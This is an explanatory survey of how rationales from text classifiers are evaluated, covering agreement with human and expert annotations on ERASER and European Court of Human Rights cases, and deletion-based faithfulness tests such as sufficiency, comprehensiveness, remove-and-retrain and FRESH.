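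Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, used the same 50 gold rationales to test a post-hoc method. They trained classifiers on a related ECtHR dataset with ten articles as labels. They scored every word with integrated gradients, then combined the word scores into one score per paragraph, adjusted for length. Their measure, precision@Oracle, is the same as R-precision.

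A random ranking scored 36.7. An ordinary classifier scored between 39.1 and 41.4, depending on whether it predicted allegations or rulings and whether it was given the allegations. Several steps to stop the classifier from relying on legally irrelevant cues raised the scores to between 44.8 and 46.0. On a second set of test cases, which the paper's own expert had marked, the best classifier scored 34.5 and a random ranking scored 28.2.

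The best of these classifiers beat chance by only about half as much as the 2021 model did on the 50 cases. The comparison is rough because the training data differ, and because Santosh and colleagues ranked every paragraph, whereas Chalkidis and colleagues ranked only the ones their model selected. The gap may mean that training a model to select paragraphs helps. It may also mean that integrated gradients is a poor guide to what a classifier used.

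Santosh and colleagues report a standard error of about three points for each score, presumably because some cases are much harder than others. The 2021 scores are based on the same 50 cases, so they must have a similar uncertainty, in addition to the variation between training runs. Comparing two models on the same cases removes some of the uncertainty that comes from differences between cases, but a gap of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

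### Overlap and accuracy in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues tested several simple models on ERASER's seven datasets. The table shows the highest token F1 on each dataset among the models that select a definite piece of text, and that model's label score. The label score is accuracy for CoS-E and macro-F1 (the average F1 over the possible labels) for the other datasets. The last two columns show how well people agreed with one another.

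| Dataset | Token F1, best model | Label score, same model | Token F1, people | Kappa, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.47 | 0.71 | – | – |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
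| Movie Reviews | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On FEVER, the best model comes close to human agreement. The texts are short, and the sentence that settles a claim probably often repeats some of the claim's words. BoolQ is at the other extreme. Each long article has a single marked passage, and the best model, a pipeline of two BERT networks, has an F1 of only 0.13. The score is low partly because the pipeline selects sentences, while the marked passages average about 110 tokens. But if it returned one 25-token sentence from inside the passage each time, its F1 would be 0.37, so it must also have missed the passage often.

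The film reviews are the clearest case of accurate labels with little overlap between the selected and marked text. The model of Lei and colleagues had a label score above 0.9 but a token F1 of only about 0.3, with or without training on marked rationales. A reviewer usually repeats an opinion many times, so a model can classify a review correctly from a few phrases and leave most of the marked text unselected.

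High overlap with human rationales can also accompany poor accuracy. On CoS-E, the BERT pipeline had a token F1 of 0.52 and answered 34% of the questions correctly, while Lei and colleagues' model had a token F1 of 0.33 and answered 48% correctly. On e-SNLI, their token F1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.70 for the pipeline and 0.69 for Lei and colleagues' model, but their label scores were 0.73 and 0.92.

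Later scores on the film reviews are much higher, mostly because of differences in scoring and implementation. Brinner and Zarrieß's self-training network had a token F1 of 0.54 and a label score of 0.975. They gave every method the correct number of words to select, whereas the ERASER models had to choose a length. Under these conditions, their version of Lei and colleagues' design had a token F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.32 in ERASER, so the new method accounts for only a little of the improvement.

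The choice of length also makes the results hard to interpret in the 2023 paper in which Brinner and Zarrieß introduced MaRC, their post-hoc method that searches for the best mask. A separate model predicted how many words each method should select. MaRC had a token F1 of 0.473, and the nine competing methods scored between 0.425 and 0.436. People had marked 31% of the words in these reviews, so selecting every word would give an F1 of about 0.48 if that share were the same in each review. All ten methods may therefore have done no better than selecting the entire review.

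### How far people agree in ERASER

Kappa scores for agreement between annotators in ERASER range from 0.62 to 0.85, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as substantial agreement or better. They did not measure agreement on the clinical trial reports, but expected it to be high because doctors had annotated them. The FEVER score was calculated from only 24 documents.

Some of these figures overstate how far annotators agree with one another. For the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own marks. Suppose three lawyers in the invented case mark paragraphs {3, 5, 6, 9}, {5, 6} and {5, 6, 8, 9}. The majority vote is {5, 6, 9}, and the lawyers' average F1 is 0.84 against that vote but 0.69 against one another.

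Two annotators marked each film review. On average, an annotator's marks covered 99% of the "majority" text, but only 69% of those marks were in it, which suggests that the majority text consisted of the words both had marked. If the two marked similar amounts, their F1 against each other would be about 0.69 instead of the 0.80 in the table. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team tested agreement more directly by marking a sample again and comparing their marks with the existing ones.

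### Two experts on the same ECtHR cases

Santosh and colleagues suggested that agreement between experts would be a natural upper bound for a model's score, but they knew of no one who had measured it. Xu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, measured it the following year with their dataset RaVE. One of their two experts had worked at the Court as a case lawyer, and the other was a law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee.

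Xu and colleagues chose 50 cases from 2019 to 2022 and used ten of them to refine the instructions. The other 40 cases average 40 paragraphs and about 2,760 words. Applicants alleged violations of 1.9 articles per case on average, which gives 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts predicted the ruling and highlighted their evidence.

The first expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the second 373. In three pairs neither expert highlighted anything, and in three more only the second did. Kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. It was negative for three pairs, between 0 and 0.2 for 22, between 0.2 and 0.4 for 38, and above 0.4 for 13. The average counts as "fair" agreement by the usual convention and is well below any agreement figure in ERASER.

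### Why the experts disagreed

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes of disagreement into those that come from the text and those that come from the annotator. In the text, the Convention's abstract wording can allow several interpretations. The Court's registry may have written the facts unclearly, with too much detail or repetition, or the experts may lack information about the allegation, such as whether it is main or subsidiary. On the annotator's side, the causes are carelessness or a clumsy annotation tool, personal judgement, and changes over time in a person's views or in the case law.

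To test some of these causes, they chose measurable signs of each and compared the experts' agreement in pairs with and without each sign. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the sign had no real effect.

| Suspected cause | Sign | Kappa without it | Kappa with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several legal interpretations | The judges were not unanimous | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
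| Several legal interpretations | The Court lists the case as a key case | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Missing information | The Court's database omits the allegation | 0.28 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| Missing information | The allegation concerns Article 6 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Personal judgement | The experts predicted different rulings | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Personal judgement | Only one expert knew the case | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

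Agreement also tended to be lower in cases with more paragraphs (correlation −0.27). Xu and colleagues used the number of paragraphs as a sign of unclear writing, but a longer text also gives two people more places to disagree.

Missing information reduced agreement the most. The experts barely agreed when the database omitted an allegation. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, has many parts, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had invoked. More precise instructions could fix both problems but would probably not raise agreement much, because kappa averaged only 0.28 even where the database listed the allegation.

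Unexpectedly, the experts agreed with one another more when the judges had split. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disputed legal questions had been settled by the time the experts did the marking. That is a little hard to believe, as the cases were at most about four years old. Another possible explanation is that judges often split over a few easily identified facts.

The experts also seem to have agreed more on the evidence when they predicted different rulings. They suggested that they may pick out the same facts but weigh them differently. The result is somewhat uncertain because Xu and colleagues define the variable as 1 when two experts made the same prediction, which would reverse the finding. But the averages imply that only about one pair in six had that value, and two specialists are unlikely to predict the same ruling so rarely. The definition is therefore probably a mistake,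 with 1 in the table meaning different predictions, consistent with their discussion.

All of these tests cover only one sign at a time, although the signs may occur together. The 76 pairs also come from only 40 cases, so many pairs share the same text.

### Models against the two experts

Xu and colleagues then compared the experts' marks with the words that most influenced the predictions of six classifiers, as measured by integrated gradients. Three classifiers received only the facts and a list of the articles allegedly violated. The other three also received the text of the article in question. Within each group, the classifiers differed only in which version of BERT they used.

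| Classifiers | Micro-F1 for rulings | Kappa with first expert | Kappa with second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 65.5 to 66.0 | 0.114 to 0.116 | 0.092 to 0.094 |
| Facts and article text | 74.4 to 74.6 | 0.115 to 0.118 | 0.093 to 0.098 |

Reading the article raised micro-F1 by almost nine points but barely changed agreement with the experts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". But the results would be the same if the better classifiers did use better evidence and integrated gradients failed to detect it, so the experiment can't show whether the fault lies in the classifiers or the method.

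The classifiers reach a kappa of about 0.1, a little under half of the 0.24 that experts reach with one another. This gap is clear, but much smaller than the classifiers' distance from a perfect kappa of 1.

### What one lawyer's marks can and cannot measure

RaVE does not show that the 2021 model, with its mRP of 53.6, matches the gold rationales better than a second lawyer would, because the two measures are too different. The biggest difference is that RaVE compares words and the 2021 benchmark compares paragraphs. Random selection also gives a kappa of 0 but an mRP of about 35. In addition, the RaVE experts marked evidence for a ruling on one article at a time, while the 2021 lawyer marked evidence for all the allegations in a case together.

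Suppose a case has 25 paragraphs of 100 words each. Two experts choose the same nine paragraphs and highlight 40 words in each, but their choices of words within a paragraph are unrelated. They share 16 highlighted words per paragraph on average. Over the whole case, they agree on 82.7% of the words, and chance would give 75.4%:

kappa = (0.827 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.30

Their R-precision on paragraphs is 1.00. If two other experts each highlighted four whole paragraphs with the same kappa of 0.30, they would share about 1.6 of the four on average, for an R-precision of 0.41. RaVE's 0.24 is therefore compatible with agreement on paragraphs well above or well below the 2021 model's score.

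Low agreement between experts is still a problem for a benchmark with one annotator. If a model selects a paragraph that the annotator left out but another competent lawyer would have marked, the selection counts as a mistake. To score 100, a model would have to reproduce one lawyer's habits as well as his legal judgement. Beyond some unknown point, a higher score may reflect only better imitation of those habits.

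One such habit is how much text an expert marks. All six classifiers in RaVE matched the first expert better, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because she highlighted more text. If they had hired only the second expert, every classifier would have scored about a fifth lower. The classifiers rank in the same order with either expert, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses a single annotator to rank models, but the differences between their scores are tiny compared with the standard errors of about 0.03.

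Agreement between experts is also not a strict upper limit on a model's score, because a model can score higher than a second expert if it finds the evidence that most experts accept and leaves out their individual choices. Suppose two lawyers mark paragraphs {3, 5, 6, 9} and {5, 6, 8, 9} in the invented case. Their F1 against each other is 0.75. A model that selects only the paragraphs they share, {5, 6, 9}, has an F1 of 0.86 against each of them.

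Experts may agree more easily when they judge passages already selected for them. In a trial by Namazov and colleagues, legal experts rated whether snippets extracted from five ECtHR cases supported the ruling. Their agreement was 0.73 for one extraction method and 0.53 for another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. Judging a snippet is a different task from finding the evidence in a whole case, so these figures cannot supply the human score that the 2021 benchmark lacks. To get that score, a second lawyer would have to mark the same 50 cases under the same instructions. This would take about 50 hours if each case took about an hour, as it did in the trial.

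## How dependence on the selected paragraphs is tested

Comparing the selected paragraphs with those a lawyer marked can show whether the classifier selected good evidence, but not whether it used that evidence to predict the label. To test whether it did, researchers delete parts of the document and run the classifier again. If it relied on the selected paragraphs, its confidence in the label should stay high when it is given only those paragraphs and fall when they are removed.

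### Three runs of the classifier

Suppose a classifier reads all twelve paragraphs of the invented case and gives Article 3 a probability of 0.90. Its rationale is {3, 5, 6, 9}. When it reads only those four paragraphs, the probability is 0.86. When it reads only the complement, the other eight, the probability is 0.70. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores from these runs:

sufficiency = full text − rationale = 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04

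comprehensiveness = full text − complement = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

A rationale should score low on sufficiency, meaning that it supports nearly the same prediction on its own, and high on comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction falls substantially when it is removed. Either score can be negative. If the rationale alone gave 0.95, sufficiency would be −0.05, and the other eight paragraphs must have lowered the prediction for Article 3.

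Both scores favour long selections. If a program selects the whole case, sufficiency is 0 and the complement is empty, so comprehensiveness is usually near its maximum. The scores are therefore comparable only between selections of similar length.

Papers also define the scores differently. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) calculate sufficiency by subtracting the fall in confidence from 1, so the invented case scores 0.96 and higher is better. They count any rise in confidence as a fall of zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

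The two tests also differ, less visibly, in their choice of label. DeYoung and colleagues track the probability of the label the classifier predicted, while Chalkidis and colleagues track the probabilities of the articles the applicant alleged were violated, whether or not the model predicted them. Suppose the applicant in the invented case also invoked Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, and the model gives it 0.08 on the full text, 0.07 on the rationale and 0.06 on the complement. Averaged over the two articles, sufficiency falls from 0.04 to 0.025 and comprehensiveness from 0.20 to 0.11, only because the model failed to recognise one of them. This must happen fairly often, since the unmasked version of the ECtHR model had an F1 of only 29.2 on Article 13. Using the true labels also means that nobody tests the grounds for a wrong prediction, which a developer would most like to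 see.

### The ECtHR results

DeYoung and colleagues did not run the deletion test on their own select-then-predict models, which they consider faithful by construction. This view assumes that the selector and predictor are separate. In the ECtHR model they share an encoder, so Chalkidis and colleagues had more reason to test for faithfulness. The table gives their results on the 1,000 test cases, averaged over five training runs. They report the standard deviation for micro-F1 but not for the other two scores.

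| Training | Micro-F1, full text | Micro-F1, rationale | Sufficiency | Micro-F1, complement | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 73.1 ± 0.6 | 69.5 ± 2.4 | 0.063 | 58.8 ± 1.5 | 0.181 |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing losses | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 68.1 ± 4.4 | 0.069 | 59.0 ± 1.5 | 0.171 |
| Sparsity and complement, comparing vectors | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 69.8 ± 0.8 | 0.043 | 59.6 ± 2.7 | 0.156 |
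| Sparsity and singularity, comparing probabilities | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 0.040 | 55.9 ± 2.8 | 0.204 |
| Silver rationales | 73.1 ± 0.5 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 0.053 | 56.7 ± 6.6 | 0.191 |

The singularity model, which also agreed best with the lawyer, has the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It keeps about 31% of the paragraphs and loses only 2.3 points of micro-F1 when given those alone, but it loses 16.9 points when given only the other 69%. On the paragraphs each model leaves out, it scores 2.9 points lower than the model with only a sparsity penalty, a difference about twice its uncertainty. The comparison with the model trained on silver rationales is inconclusive because that model's results varied so much between runs.

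The complement penalty was meant to leave little evidence in the dropped paragraphs, but the model predicted the labels from them at least as well with the penalty (59.0 and 59.6) as without it (58.8). One possible reason is that this version of the training also teaches the model to classify from complements. The version that compares vectors comes second on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, so ranking by only one of these scores can be misleading.

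Chalkidis and colleagues do not report scores for a random selection of the same length, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.204 comes from removing the right paragraphs and how much from removing almost a third of the case.

### Why the discarded paragraphs still predict the label

A micro-F1 of 55.9 on the complement is high, given that a random classifier scores 30.8. This is partly because the complement still contains good evidence, since in a typical case the model missed about four of the nine paragraphs that the lawyer marked. Paragraphs in the same case also repeat facts.

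Other paragraphs reveal the topic without supporting the allegation. In the invented case, the complement still contains an arrest, a complaint to a prosecutor and a stay in hospital. A lawyer would not cite any of these as grounds for an Article 3 complaint, but they make such a complaint more likely. Article 6 is so common in the data that a model can often guess it from very little text. Some information may also leak between paragraphs, as Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge, because the model drops paragraphs only after combining information across them.

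Redundant evidence can make comprehensiveness very low even when the classifier did use the selected text. Suppose paragraph 5, the accusation, and paragraph 6, the injuries, are each enough to convince a classifier:

| Paragraphs the classifier reads | Probability of Article 3 |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.90 |
| All except 5 | 0.88 |
| All except 6 | 0.87 |
| All except 5 and 6 | 0.35 |

A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that the classifier ignored a paragraph, because another paragraph may be enough to support the same label. A rationale of paragraph 6 alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.03, but a rationale of both paragraphs has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Carton and colleagues found a real case in a Wikipedia editor's comment that contained two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. On their reversed scale, the marked text had a sufficiency of 1.0, but its comprehensiveness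 was 0.001 because the other insult was enough for the classifier to recognise a personal attack.

Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the classifier never used the selected paragraphs or that it had a substitute for them. High comprehensiveness is easier to interpret, because a large change in the prediction means that the deletion affected the classifier in some way.

### Deleting different amounts of text

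Post-hoc methods rank words without setting a cut-off. To test them, DeYoung and colleagues kept the top-ranked words, up to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the falls in confidence, so that the result didn't depend on one length.

If the probability starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.89, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, the falls are 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. The formula also counts the starting point, where the fall is zero, so the average is 0.81 / 6 = 0.135. These averages tend to be lower than a score from a single large deletion, so they aren't directly comparable with the ECtHR figures. The steps would also need changing for paragraphs, because 1% of a 25-paragraph case is only a quarter of a paragraph.

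DeYoung and colleagues used these averages to compare several ways of scoring words for the same classifier. The next table shows two of these methods, attention weights and LIME. AUPRC measures agreement with human marks, and higher is better for both measures.

| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | AUPRC, random | Compr., attention | Compr., LIME | Compr., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
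| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

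Attention agrees better with human marks on five of the seven datasets, while LIME has higher comprehensiveness on all seven. The difference is clearest on the common-sense questions in CoS-E. There, LIME's ranking agrees with human marks slightly less than a random ranking does, but removing its top words lowers the classifier's confidence three times as much as removing random words does. Removing attention's top words has hardly more effect than removing random ones. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME does better on both measures, so there is no general trade-off between agreeing with people and finding what the classifier depends on.

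LIME has an advantage in this test because it chooses words by hiding text and watching the prediction, which is roughly how the test scores them. The results for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the datasets with the longest documents, provide little evidence for or against dependence, because the classifier for those two was an older type of network that performed poorly, and its predictions barely changed whatever words were removed.

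### Comparing with an empty input

A fall of 0.20 means more for some classifiers than for others. One that gives Article 3 a probability of 0.68 before reading anything has only 0.22 to lose from a starting point of 0.90. Carton and colleagues therefore run the classifier on an empty input as well. They call the gap between the full text and the empty input the null difference, and express both scores as shares of it:

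normalized sufficiency = (rationale − empty) / (full text − empty)

normalized comprehensiveness = (full text − complement) / (full text − empty)

If the classifier in the invented case gives a probability of 0.50 on an empty input, the null difference is 0.40. Normalized sufficiency is then 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, so the rationale alone restores 90% of the confidence that the text adds. Normalized comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, so removing the rationale eliminates half of that added confidence. Higher is better for both measures. If the empty-input probability were 0.10, normalized comprehensiveness would be 0.25.

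Most of the Wikipedia comments contain no attack, and the annotators marked nothing in them. The classifier had learned to label comments harmless by default, so an empty rationale for "makes sense . have a good one ." had a sufficiency of 0.971 on the reversed scale. After normalization, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text. In FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalization removed most of that gap. Similar gaps remained in the film reviews and MultiRC, so the classifier's default label can't explain those.

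Normalized comprehensiveness is too sensitive to small changes in probability when the null difference, the gap between the probabilities for the full text and an empty input, is small. If the full text gives 0.90 and the empty input 0.89, a change of 0.005 in the probability for the text without the selected paragraphs moves the score by half the scale.

Chalkidis and colleagues did not test an empty input, but their random classifier can serve as a crude substitute. Measured by micro-F1 instead of probability, the singularity model keeps about 95% of its lead over that classifier when it reads only its rationales, and loses about 40% of the lead when the rationales are removed.

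### How human rationales do

If people's rationales correctly identified the text a classifier should use, they ought to do well in a deletion test. Carton and colleagues checked this on six datasets: the Wikipedia comments, short film-review extracts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and four of the ERASER datasets. They trained four kinds of classifier, ranging from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to RoBERTa, a later version of BERT.

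The human rationales often scored badly. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate classifier, but on five of the six datasets the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and much lower for the simpler models. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. A sufficiency score therefore depends on the classifier and its stage of training as well as on the rationale.

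A low sufficiency score can result from a bad rationale or from a classifier that fails to understand a good one, and the score alone doesn't show which. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator left the album's title out of the marked evidence, and sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. In another example, sufficiency was 0.002 even though the annotator had marked enough to show that a man who "sits on a couch" is not lying down. The classifier had apparently not learned that sitting and lying exclude each other.

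A classifier can become less confident without making worse predictions. Human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 on MultiRC, but RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the rationales than from the full texts. On SST, where sufficiency was almost the same, RoBERTa was less accurate with the rationales than with the full texts.

A method could therefore select exactly the paragraphs that people marked and still get a mediocre deletion score. Chalkidis and colleagues tested only their models' selections, so it is unknown how the ECtHR lawyer's rationales would score.

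### Fidelity curves

Sufficiency doesn't reveal whether a rationale contains padding. Carton and colleagues look for it by moving a random share of the rationale's words into the complement, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and recalculating both normalized scores at each step. They call the results fidelity curves. How quickly each curve falls suggests what the rationale is made of:

| Type of rationale | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness |
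|---|---|---|
| Brief, with nothing to spare | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant text | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Made of parts that depend on each other | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

The same idea works for paragraphs. If paragraphs 5 and 6 are each enough for the classifier to predict Article 3, moving one of them into the complement does little harm to the rationale, but comprehensiveness falls sharply because the complement now contains convincing evidence. If the classifier instead needs both the clean custody record in paragraph 3 and the injuries in paragraph 6, moving either one leaves neither the rationale nor the complement with enough evidence for the label.

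Human rationales for the film reviews, the SST extracts and the Wikipedia comments followed the redundant pattern. In e-SNLI the parts depended on each other. In MultiRC they largely did too, which makes sense because its questions require several sentences to answer. Both curves for FEVER fell fast. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text, although under their own scheme it indicates a brief rationale. ECtHR rationales would probably mix redundant and dependent parts. The lawyer remarked that part of a rationale could often justify the allegation, which suggests redundancy, but the custody record is useless alone.

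### Retraining after deletion

A classifier trained on complete documents may lose confidence when paragraphs are removed just because the result looks unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in an image classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The classifier correctly identified 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

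ROAR (remove and retrain) ranks the pixels in every training and test image, deletes the highest-ranked share and trains new classifiers on what is left. Deleting pixels by a good ranking should lower the new classifiers' accuracy more than deleting random pixels. One test used artificial data with 4 useful features and 12 useless ones, and the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, so the ranking appeared to work, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

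On real photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top pixels instead of deleting them, which is closer to a sufficiency test, but the methods then scored almost the same. ROAR is biased towards blurry pixel rankings, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023).

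Redundancy is a problem for ROAR too. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely entirely on "great", and a faithful method will rank that word first. After "great" is deleted, a retrained classifier can use "liked" and remain just as accurate, so the faithful method appears to have failed. Madsen and colleagues solve this by recalculating the ranking after each round of deletion and retraining, so that "liked" is identified and deleted in the next round.

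One study tested four methods of ranking words by importance on eight text datasets. A method scored 0 if deleting its top-ranked words reduced accuracy no more than deleting random words, and 100 if accuracy fell immediately to its level with no text. No method was best in every test. The two datasets of medical records are the most relevant to court cases because the records are long, at over 2,000 tokens each. For a network with built-in attention, attention weights scored 66.5 on records labelled for diabetes but only 7.6 on those labelled for anaemia. The poor results for attention in ERASER therefore don't hold for every classifier.

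Integrated gradients scored 11.4 on the diabetes records, while plain gradients scored 57.4 with about a fiftieth of the computation. This adds to the doubt about integrated gradients in the ECtHR studies by Santosh and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, though only a test on the same classifiers could settle it.

Deletion can also leak the label. If a method removes "bad" from negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leaves it in positive ones, a retrained classifier can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues point out that this can make the method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

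The main drawback of retraining is that it tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining. A court that wanted to know why its program flagged Article 3 would learn only what newly trained programs of the same design could do without certain text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes including masked inputs in the classifier's original training, so that inputs with deletions resemble those it was trained on. This is already true of the ECtHR model to some extent, since it learned to predict from partly masked cases.

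### Partial deletion

Another way to make deletion less abrupt is to remove part of each word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set a random share of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. For comprehensiveness, the share rises with the word's importance, so a word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its vector. For sufficiency, the share falls with importance, so the same word keeps about 80%. Every word is weighted by its score, and no cutoff is needed to separate the rationale from the rest of the text.

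Zhao and Aletras assume that a real scoring method is more faithful than random scores, so they judge each test by how often it rates the real method higher, using five scoring methods and four datasets. Replacing full deletion with partial deletion raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Partial deletion did worse in two comparisons, for comprehensiveness on MultiRC and for sufficiency on news articles.

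The improvement is clear, but the figures are low, given that tossing a coin would give 0.5. Ties may explain part of this, since they count against a test and are more likely when the test treats all negative falls as zero. The scoring methods may also have often been no better than random, as Hooker and colleagues found for images. If so, the assumption behind the comparison fails.

### What sufficiency predicts

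Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficient rationales contain the clearest evidence for the label and are therefore the most useful text for teaching a classifier. They used four small language models on tasks such as detecting arguments, hate speech and names. They used the usual sufficiency score, where lower is better, and based it on the correct label.

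They first trained models to find the words in the human rationales. How well the models did this was unrelated to sufficiency. They then trained classifiers with an extra penalty that directed their attention towards the marked words. This sometimes helped a good deal. When BERT had to detect arguments on topics it had not seen in training, its F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. But sufficiency did not reliably predict where the penalty would help. The correlation for BERT was −0.49, which is in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it could easily be due to chance. The other models showed little or no relationship.

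Among individual texts, classifiers tended to be right more often on those with a high sufficiency value, meaning that the rationale alone was a poor substitute for the full text. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite. On the tasks where the extra training had helped most, the gap in correct predictions between the top and bottom tenth of texts was 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

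Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With two possible labels, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which means the prediction is right. It can fall below −0.5 only if that probability is below 0.5, which means the prediction is wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed thresholds at these two values in the argument data. The ECtHR scores also use the correct labels, so they depend on accuracy in the same way.

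Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the score "contextual impact", because it measures how much the surrounding text changes the prediction. On this reading, the ECtHR model's score of 0.040 means that the unselected paragraphs add little to its confidence once it has the selected ones, though the selected paragraphs could still be the wrong ones to show a lawyer.

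## How sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can mislead

A model can get excellent deletion scores with a selection that explains nothing. Suppose a select-then-predict model keeps only paragraph 1 of the invented case, which gives the applicant's year of birth and his job as an electrician. If the model still assigns Article 3 a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the full case, its sufficiency is 0.02, which is nearly perfect. Nothing in paragraph 1 suggests ill-treatment, so the prediction must depend on other information. That information may have leaked into paragraph 1 from the rest of the case, or the choice of paragraph 1 may itself signal the label.

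### Leakage between paragraphs

The ECtHR model mixes information between paragraphs before it drops any, so the vector for paragraph 1 can contain traces of the beating in paragraph 5 and the broken ribs in paragraph 6. The mask sets the vectors for paragraphs 5 and 6 to zero, but it cannot remove their traces from the vector for paragraph 1. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge this leak but don't measure it.

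Leakage makes sufficiency look better, because the selected paragraphs' vectors contain information from the whole case, and comprehensiveness look worse, because the unselected paragraphs' vectors contain information from the selected ones. The ECtHR model's sufficiency may therefore look better than it should, and its comprehensiveness may be too low. A test could give the model the selected paragraphs as if they were the whole case, so that they could exchange information only with each other. In the example above, the probability of Article 3 would then fall sharply.

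*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes FRESH, a method that prevents leakage by using a separate predictor that never receives the dropped text. FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores their words by the classifier's attention or gradients. It then extracts the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, and trains a new classifier on these extracts alone. The word scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one makes the prediction using only the extract.

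FRESH loses some accuracy. The table compares the macro-F1 scores of a classifier that reads the full text with those of the best version of FRESH on each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
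| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is largest on SST, where the texts average only 17 words, so a fifth of one is three or four words. On the long film reviews, the loss is one point, which is encouraging for court cases. FRESH also did better than the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues on every dataset except AG News, where it scored one point lower.

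To stop leakage, the ECtHR model would need a separate encoder for the predictor, and that encoder would have to receive only the selected paragraphs. The model would therefore have to apply the mask before mixing information across paragraphs. The selector could still read the whole case, which it needs to do to recognise that the clean custody record in paragraph 3 matters.

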